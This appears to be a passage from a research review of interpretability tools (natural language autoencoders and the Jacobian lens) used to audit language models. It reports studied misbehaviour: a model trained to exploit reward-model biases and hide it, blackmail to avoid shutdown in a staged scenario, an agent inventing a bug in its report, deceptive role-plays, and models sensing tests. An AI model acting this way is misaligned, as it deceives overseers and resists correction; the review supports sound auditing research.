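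The original description scored better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In tests on 35 conversations, it scored better than versions with one altered claim 60.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 47 to 73 per cent, which includes chance. Altering one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the real state by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording a description therefore worsened its score far more than changing a fact did.

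Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which weakens the experiment. Lek and colleagues measured an assertion risk of 92.6 per cent for Anthropic's released Qwen autoencoder, though on different texts. If the original claim was already false, even a perfect test would not reliably score it above another false one, so the 60.2 per cent may understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones. The small angles still show that a single claim contributes little to the score.

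In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reversed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder. Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if reversing it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. Only about 2 per cent of the claims were grounded, or between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent depending on the threshold. This is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the state only 28 per cent of the time. A probe on the same states recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject, so the verbalizer probably added many details that the state did not contain.

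A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes with exactly known content. In all five standard runs, the describer and reconstructor developed private codes like the wedding in Paris. The reconstructor relied on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored. The released Qwen autoencoder seems largely free of this problem. Denamganaï found that when an outside model reworded its descriptions without changing their meaning, the rebuilt vector typically moved only 2.1 per cent of the way towards another conversation's vector.

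### Changing the reward, or changing the model

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward, which may not increase when a description adds true information. For example, a state might be equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. A description that correctly calls it horizontal rules out up and down. If the reconstructor then guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the true description does not increase the reward.

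In their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor gets the description and a noisy copy of the state, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose right over up. The verbalizer's reward adds up how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels, so it can reward information that leaves the average state unchanged.

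A description can also earn this reward with false claims, so only an experiment could show whether the reward reduces them. The last column of the table is an F1 score for predicting from the description whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification, with equal weight for the three outcomes.

| Model | Training | Assertion risk (%) | Questions about the text (%) | Type of response (F1, %) |
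|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 80.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8 | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 |

Assertion risk fell by 8.5 to 17 percentage points with little loss of usefulness, but predictions of the response got worse for two of the three models. More than 60 per cent of the claims still lacked support. Under Flow-NLA, assertion risk stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the method mainly prevents training from raising it. Lek and colleagues used an AI judge throughout and caution that other differences between the runs may explain some of the improvement.

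Dingeto proposes to leave the verbalizer alone and train the model under study instead. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to one of the model's layers during training and adds their errors to the usual loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × error of the predictors

Each predictor has to recover chosen content from the state, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. The weight w sets how much this counts toward the total loss. To reduce that loss, the model has to keep the content in a form that a linear probe can read.

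After RECAP training, fresh probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, detected up to 64 chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without the predictors. Any loss in language-modelling performance was too small to distinguish from zero. A new verbalizer for the RECAP model was correct on about 44 to 46 per cent of the words it named, compared with about 6 per cent for one on the comparison model. More than half of the RECAP verbalizer's statements were still wrong, but the probe ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto also replaced true words in the descriptions with the false ones that gave the best reconstruction scores. The probe still detected these with an AUROC of 0.952, while the probe on the comparison model fell to 0.508.

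RECAP protects only the chosen content, and its probe had no advantage on other words. The readable form also fades within a few hundred steps of later training unless the predictors stay in place. Copying the probed state between runs hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the model may store the content without using it. Developers must also know in advance what they will want to check, which is difficult for a motive nobody has thought of.

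### Russian replies and a hidden motive

Auditors often use natural language autoencoders because they don't yet know what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language early and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

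The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker, so the team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. This does not by itself prove that the examples caused the replies, but it confirms that they exist without relying on any description of the model's internal states.

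A benchmark for audits gave more systematic evidence. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model's developers had trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and had then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if its report established that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

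Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without any access to the training data. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents connect a strange habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to the motive behind it. It did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

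Two details of the set-up favour the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had widened the grading rules to credit evidence from internal states, which an earlier version of the grader had undervalued. Their verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so its descriptions may have come partly from that training rather than entirely from the state. The choice of layer mattered too, since descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention reward models.

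A memory of this kind cannot explain the results of Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. They subtracted the original model's internal state from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer trained only on the original model. The verbalizer's descriptions named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The word was easiest to read at positions before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not have to write anything. They also tried a harder task, detecting models that had become more broadly misaligned through narrow training on harmful advice. There, the method beat a baseline without access to internal states but not the best existing methods.

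Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect arithmetic on states. They combined the states for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the description contained the fourth word, "queen". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted one. In cases where the third word's state alone never produced the expected word, the combined state produced it 77 to 82 per cent of the time. These verbalizers can therefore be quite accurate about a single strong concept in the state, even though most of what they write about ordinary text is unsupported.

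### Why unreliable descriptions can yield good hypotheses

An auditor looking for an explanation needs one correct idea among several and a way to recognise it. If ten independent suggestions each have a 25 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. An auditor who can check all ten will therefore probably find a correct explanation, but one who believes all ten will accept seven or eight false ones on average.

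Auditors can also pick out the claims that are more likely to be true before checking any of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more often true when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Suppose a claim has a 25 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 3), and a true claim is five times as likely as a false one to recur at any other position. One repetition raises the odds to 5 to 3, and a second raises them to 25 to 3, or 89 per cent. The real gain must be smaller, because neighbouring states are similar and the verbalizer can repeat a mistake. The team also trusts themes more than details, and the Russian case depended on a theme.

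This works only if a separate method can check the idea. In another of their cases, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used it instead of the tool's result. A trace of the features that contributed to the answer supported this account.

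Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where auditors need them most, such as when they want to know whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model had never written that it suspected a test. They flagged more transcripts when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to flag fewer when the prompts were more realistic.

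A state that represented only the prompt's artificial look or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way. So the results are good evidence that something in the state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that it is a belief about being tested.

The same question applies to an experiment with edited descriptions. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an internal state from the system prompt, then steered the model as in the rabbit-to-mouse edit. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This was the predicted effect, so the state influences the choice, but that state could be a belief about the reward or just a representation of the instruction.

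A description that doesn't mention a motive is poor evidence that the motive is absent. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model's own writing did. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage where the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside that passage did not mention the suspicion.

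## The Jacobian lens: a readout checked by swaps, ablation and training

Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder can go wrong partly because a model must learn to write them. The *Jacobian lens* needs no such training because it is a fixed matrix for each layer, calculated from the model under study. It turns an internal state into a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it by editing states, removing parts of them and retraining a model. When they swapped one readable concept for another during a silent two-step inference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

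### From a state to a list of words

A small change to the state at one layer and position affects the final-layer states at that position and at all later ones. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a table of these effects, where ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of positions where t′ is the same as t or later:

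J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read a state h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before it. The single matrix J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the state unchanged.

The averaging matters because a state's effect depends on the context. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in every passage. It also raises the score of one other word by 1, but that word differs in each passage, such as "eight" in one about legs and "silk" in one about webs. In any single passage, the other word shows the larger effect. Over ten passages, the average is 0.2 for "spider" and 0.1 for each of the others, so the lens links the direction to "spider".

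In a commentary that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the averaging the conceptual heart of the method (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They think it separates what a model is ready to report from what only affects its output in one context. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this reading. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and added the lens vector for "lightning" to its states while it read the message. The model did not write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought.

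Averaging can also hide a direction's effect. If the direction raises a word's score in half of the passages and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. The Jacobian also describes only the effect of small changes, but two real states can differ greatly.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with two older methods, the tuned lens and the logit lens, on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated middle step was Mars. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but fragments such as "valea" below layer 58. The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, it recovered that step more reliably than the other two, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.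 The tuned lens would have scored best on a decoding test that used the model's output as the correct answer, even though it tends to skip the steps that researchers want to see.

### Exchanging one hidden step for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced that representation with the one for "ant" to test whether the model used it.

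Every token has a lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W J_ℓ. If V is a matrix with the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as its columns, the swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the amounts c of the two vectors that best account for the state, and c′ holds the same two amounts in reverse order. If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited state contains 1 and 5. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After this edit, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

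On 50 such questions, swapping in a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind made the new answer the most probable one in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would only replace one answer with another. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers, so the model was using the representation of the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

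They then tested whether the lens had found a special part of the state or just one of many directions that would have worked. For each hidden step, they built a second vector without the lens, by averaging states from prompts that implied the same concept. They split this vector into a *lens-readable part* and a remainder. The lens-readable part is the closest match to the vector that a small number of lens vectors can form when added in positive amounts. (Without a limit on their number, the lens vectors could form almost any state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions.) They did the same in a simpler test, in which the model thought of an item such as a sport and then named it.

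| What they exchanged | Names the new item (%) | Answer follows the new hidden step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| Lens-readable part of the second vector | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with lens amounts held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The naming test was passed if the new item entered the model's five most probable words, while the reasoning test required the two-step answer to rank first. The lens-readable part held 6 to 7 per cent of the second vector's variance in the naming test and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning test, but produced most of the effect.

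The naming results follow partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's words. Shafran and Geva found that only a few directions have much effect on the output. The reasoning results are better evidence, because the way the vector for "ant" is constructed doesn't guarantee that a later layer will use it to look up a number of legs.

Another test applied the same edit to different questions. Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to those for China. Anthropic concludes that all four computations use one shared representation. The full results support this for countries, where 42 of 48 swaps worked, but not for every kind of concept. Across countries, months, animals and number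 words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, but none of the 48 with number words did. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had read only weakly before the swap, so the model may represent small numbers in a form that their lens vectors do not capture, or calculate with them in some other way.

### The same word, used in one task and ignored in another

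Whether the model uses a word that the lens finds can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal states at the question accompanying the passage. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The lens had found the name of the language about equally often in all of these tasks.

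That experiment edited only the states at the question, so the model could still have used readable traces of "Spanish" in the passage when it continued the text. To avoid this problem, a second experiment edited every position. The model read text with lines of roughly equal length, which it can continue correctly only by tracking their length. When it continued the text, the lens found almost no numbers, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same edit changed the answer to "65". The results were similar across eleven passages.

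A word's absence from the lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have represented their length in some form, but the lens showed the number only when the task required the model to state it or reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues see the same limit in safety monitoring, because a harmful behaviour might not appear in the lens at all if training has made it automatic enough.

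### Removing what the lens can read

A broader test removed the ten most active lens vectors from the state at every position, over bands of layers of different widths. It kept the vectors for any of the ten most probable next tokens, so that the edit would not simply stop the model from producing its likely next word.

The edits changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text than on the two-step questions, where editing the widest band reduced accuracy almost to zero. In tests on fourteen tasks, the edits hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5.

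Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks also differ in how the model had to answer. In most of those where performance held up, it chose from a few options or copied words from a text, while those where performance fell usually required it to compose an answer. The edit protects only words that are probable as the next token, so it could have removed words that the model was preparing to write slightly later. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also fell below Haiku's level, which fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that recalling simple facts does not involve the lens-readable part.

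School arithmetic problems allow a cleaner comparison because the problems are the same in both conditions. The edit harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. We would expect this if the lens-readable part normally holds the intermediate results, and a general inability to compose text would not easily explain it. The tasks on which performance held up are less informative, because a model may have another way to reach the answer, as it did in some of the experiments on latent thoughts.

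The researchers also removed specific words. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. The unedited model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. Removing 28 tokens related to tests and fiction reduced the first figure to 3 per cent and raised blackmail attempts to 13 of 180. In most edited runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The comparison with the unedited model does not show how often removing 28 unrelated tokens would have led to blackmail.

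### Training on an interruption that never comes

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks, stopped each at a random turn and added a question asking the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. A copy of the model wrote the reflections after being given twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then trained Haiku to produce these reflections without seeing the principles. The training rewarded only the reflections, not the model's conduct in the tasks.

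The researchers tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to write a progress report. In 100 short role-plays, the instructions contained a hidden aim to deceive the user. A language model scored the answers from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive). The last column shows the scores after they removed the lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training.

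| Test | Model | Unedited | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | Before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim | After training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the test with invented bugs, the removal undid most of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged, so the gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. In the test with hidden aims, the removal made both models more deceptive, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of what training changed in the second test must therefore depend on something other than these 63 words.

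Fine-tuning on thousands of texts about honesty could make a model more honest in many ways, so the drop in deception is less surprising than the theory suggests. The ablation is the part that tests the proposed route, but the researchers chose the words by their activity on the same benchmark prompts where they then removed them. Removing the directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" could also make an open admission harder to write, and this would affect the untrained model less because it made fewer admissions to begin with. Removing the same words from a model that had learned to be honest by another method would help to separate these explanations.

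### What a list of tokens leaves out

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries and "blackmail" may appear only as "black". It also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model has nothing readable there or the averaged matrix misses it. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to them.

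A word the lens returns can also be just an association. After the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the lens returned "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Partway through such a list, it returned nearly all the animals, including those still to come. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that many of these may be facets of one object or scene. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer. An auditor who counts each word the lens returns as a separate thought will therefore overestimate the number of thoughts.

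The lens and the natural language autoencoder also sometimes disagree. In the case of the unexpected Russian reply, the lens returned no Russian-related words at the early positions where the autoencoder's descriptions already mentioned the language. An AI auditor that used the lens scored 6.0 out of 10 on claims about this case, and one that used the autoencoder scored 9.9. The two auditors did about equally well on four of the six cases tested. The test treated the autoencoder's findings as the correct answers, so it cannot show which tool was right.

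### Longer concepts and open models

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways to read concepts that span several tokens. Their *template lens* averages the states at the end of many passages that lead up to a given word, to get a vector for it however many tokens it has. When they swapped the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer changed from Russian to German. But someone has to list the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes returns the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Their *oracle lens* trains another model to propose whole phrases, which takes much more computation.

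*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) proposed *Concept Lens*, a method that needs less computation. It takes tokens that the Jacobian lens ranks highly, such as "black", and has the model complete each one using the original prompt, which may give "black hole". It then gives the model each candidate phrase followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris, and uses the states at that sentence to build a vector for the phrase. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the original state. This ranking is important because the prompt is in the model's context when it proposes a phrase, so it could suggest a plausible concept that the state does not contain.

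Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 questions with a hidden concept of several tokens, using five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the hidden concept reached the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6 per cent of questions, compared with 21.7 per cent for the template lens. A version based on the R-lens, a variant designed to work better in early layers, reached 54.5 per cent. When they added the correct concept to the candidates by hand, the Jacobian-lens version ranked it in the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of questions, depending on the model. Most misses therefore happened because the method never proposed the right phrase. This is another reason not to conclude that a model isn't representing a concept just because the method doesn't list it.

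They also swapped one hidden concept for another, using vectors based on the Jacobian lens. The new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one left it in 15.7 per cent of trials with Qwen3.6-27B and 59.0 per cent with Llama-3.3-70B. The other three models fell in between. Random directions of the same size did this in less than 2 per cent of trials. This standard is easier to meet than making the new answer the most probable one, but the results show that such swaps work on models other than Claude and when another team runs them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the invited commentaries, also independently replicated some of the original findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models, so others can repeat the tests.

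### When the readable word is false

The swaps are strong evidence on steering, and the known hidden steps are a good test of decoding. The evidence on free-running text is weaker, because most of the swaps were scored only on the next word. In one couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. The blackmail and honesty experiments scored complete, freely written answers, but they removed whole groups of words and included no prediction of what the model would write instead.

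The experiments provide the least evidence about accuracy. Successfully swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the model's answer wrong, since animals that spin webs still have eight legs, and the lens then returns "ant" as readily as it returned "spider". The model answered nearly all of the two-step questions correctly before any edit, so these questions show little about what the lens returns when a model makes its own mistakes.

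Gurnee and colleagues showed directly that the lens can read out a false word. They gave the model a function written in JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The lens reading for "python" rose, but the reading from a probe for real Python code, with its lens-readable part removed, hardly changed. In four experiments of this kind, with 24 examples each, the instruction typically raised the lens reading for the false word by several standard deviations but moved the probe reading by no more than about one. Examples that really had the property moved the probe reading by three to six. The model's internal state thus contained the false word in readable form while other parts of the state still reflected the real code. An auditor could not tell from the word alone whether the model believed that the code was Python or was only pretending.

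Lens readings that suggest a model thinks it is being tested have the same ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues scored transcripts from Opus 4.6 by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared in the lens. The score rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, but on six of sixteen evaluations it was no higher on average than in real conversations with users. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" were correct, because researchers had invented the executive and his emails. If a model mistook a real emergency for a test, the lens could return the same words, and removing their representations could change the model's behaviour just as much. An auditor would have to find out whether the emergency was real to tell the two cases apart.
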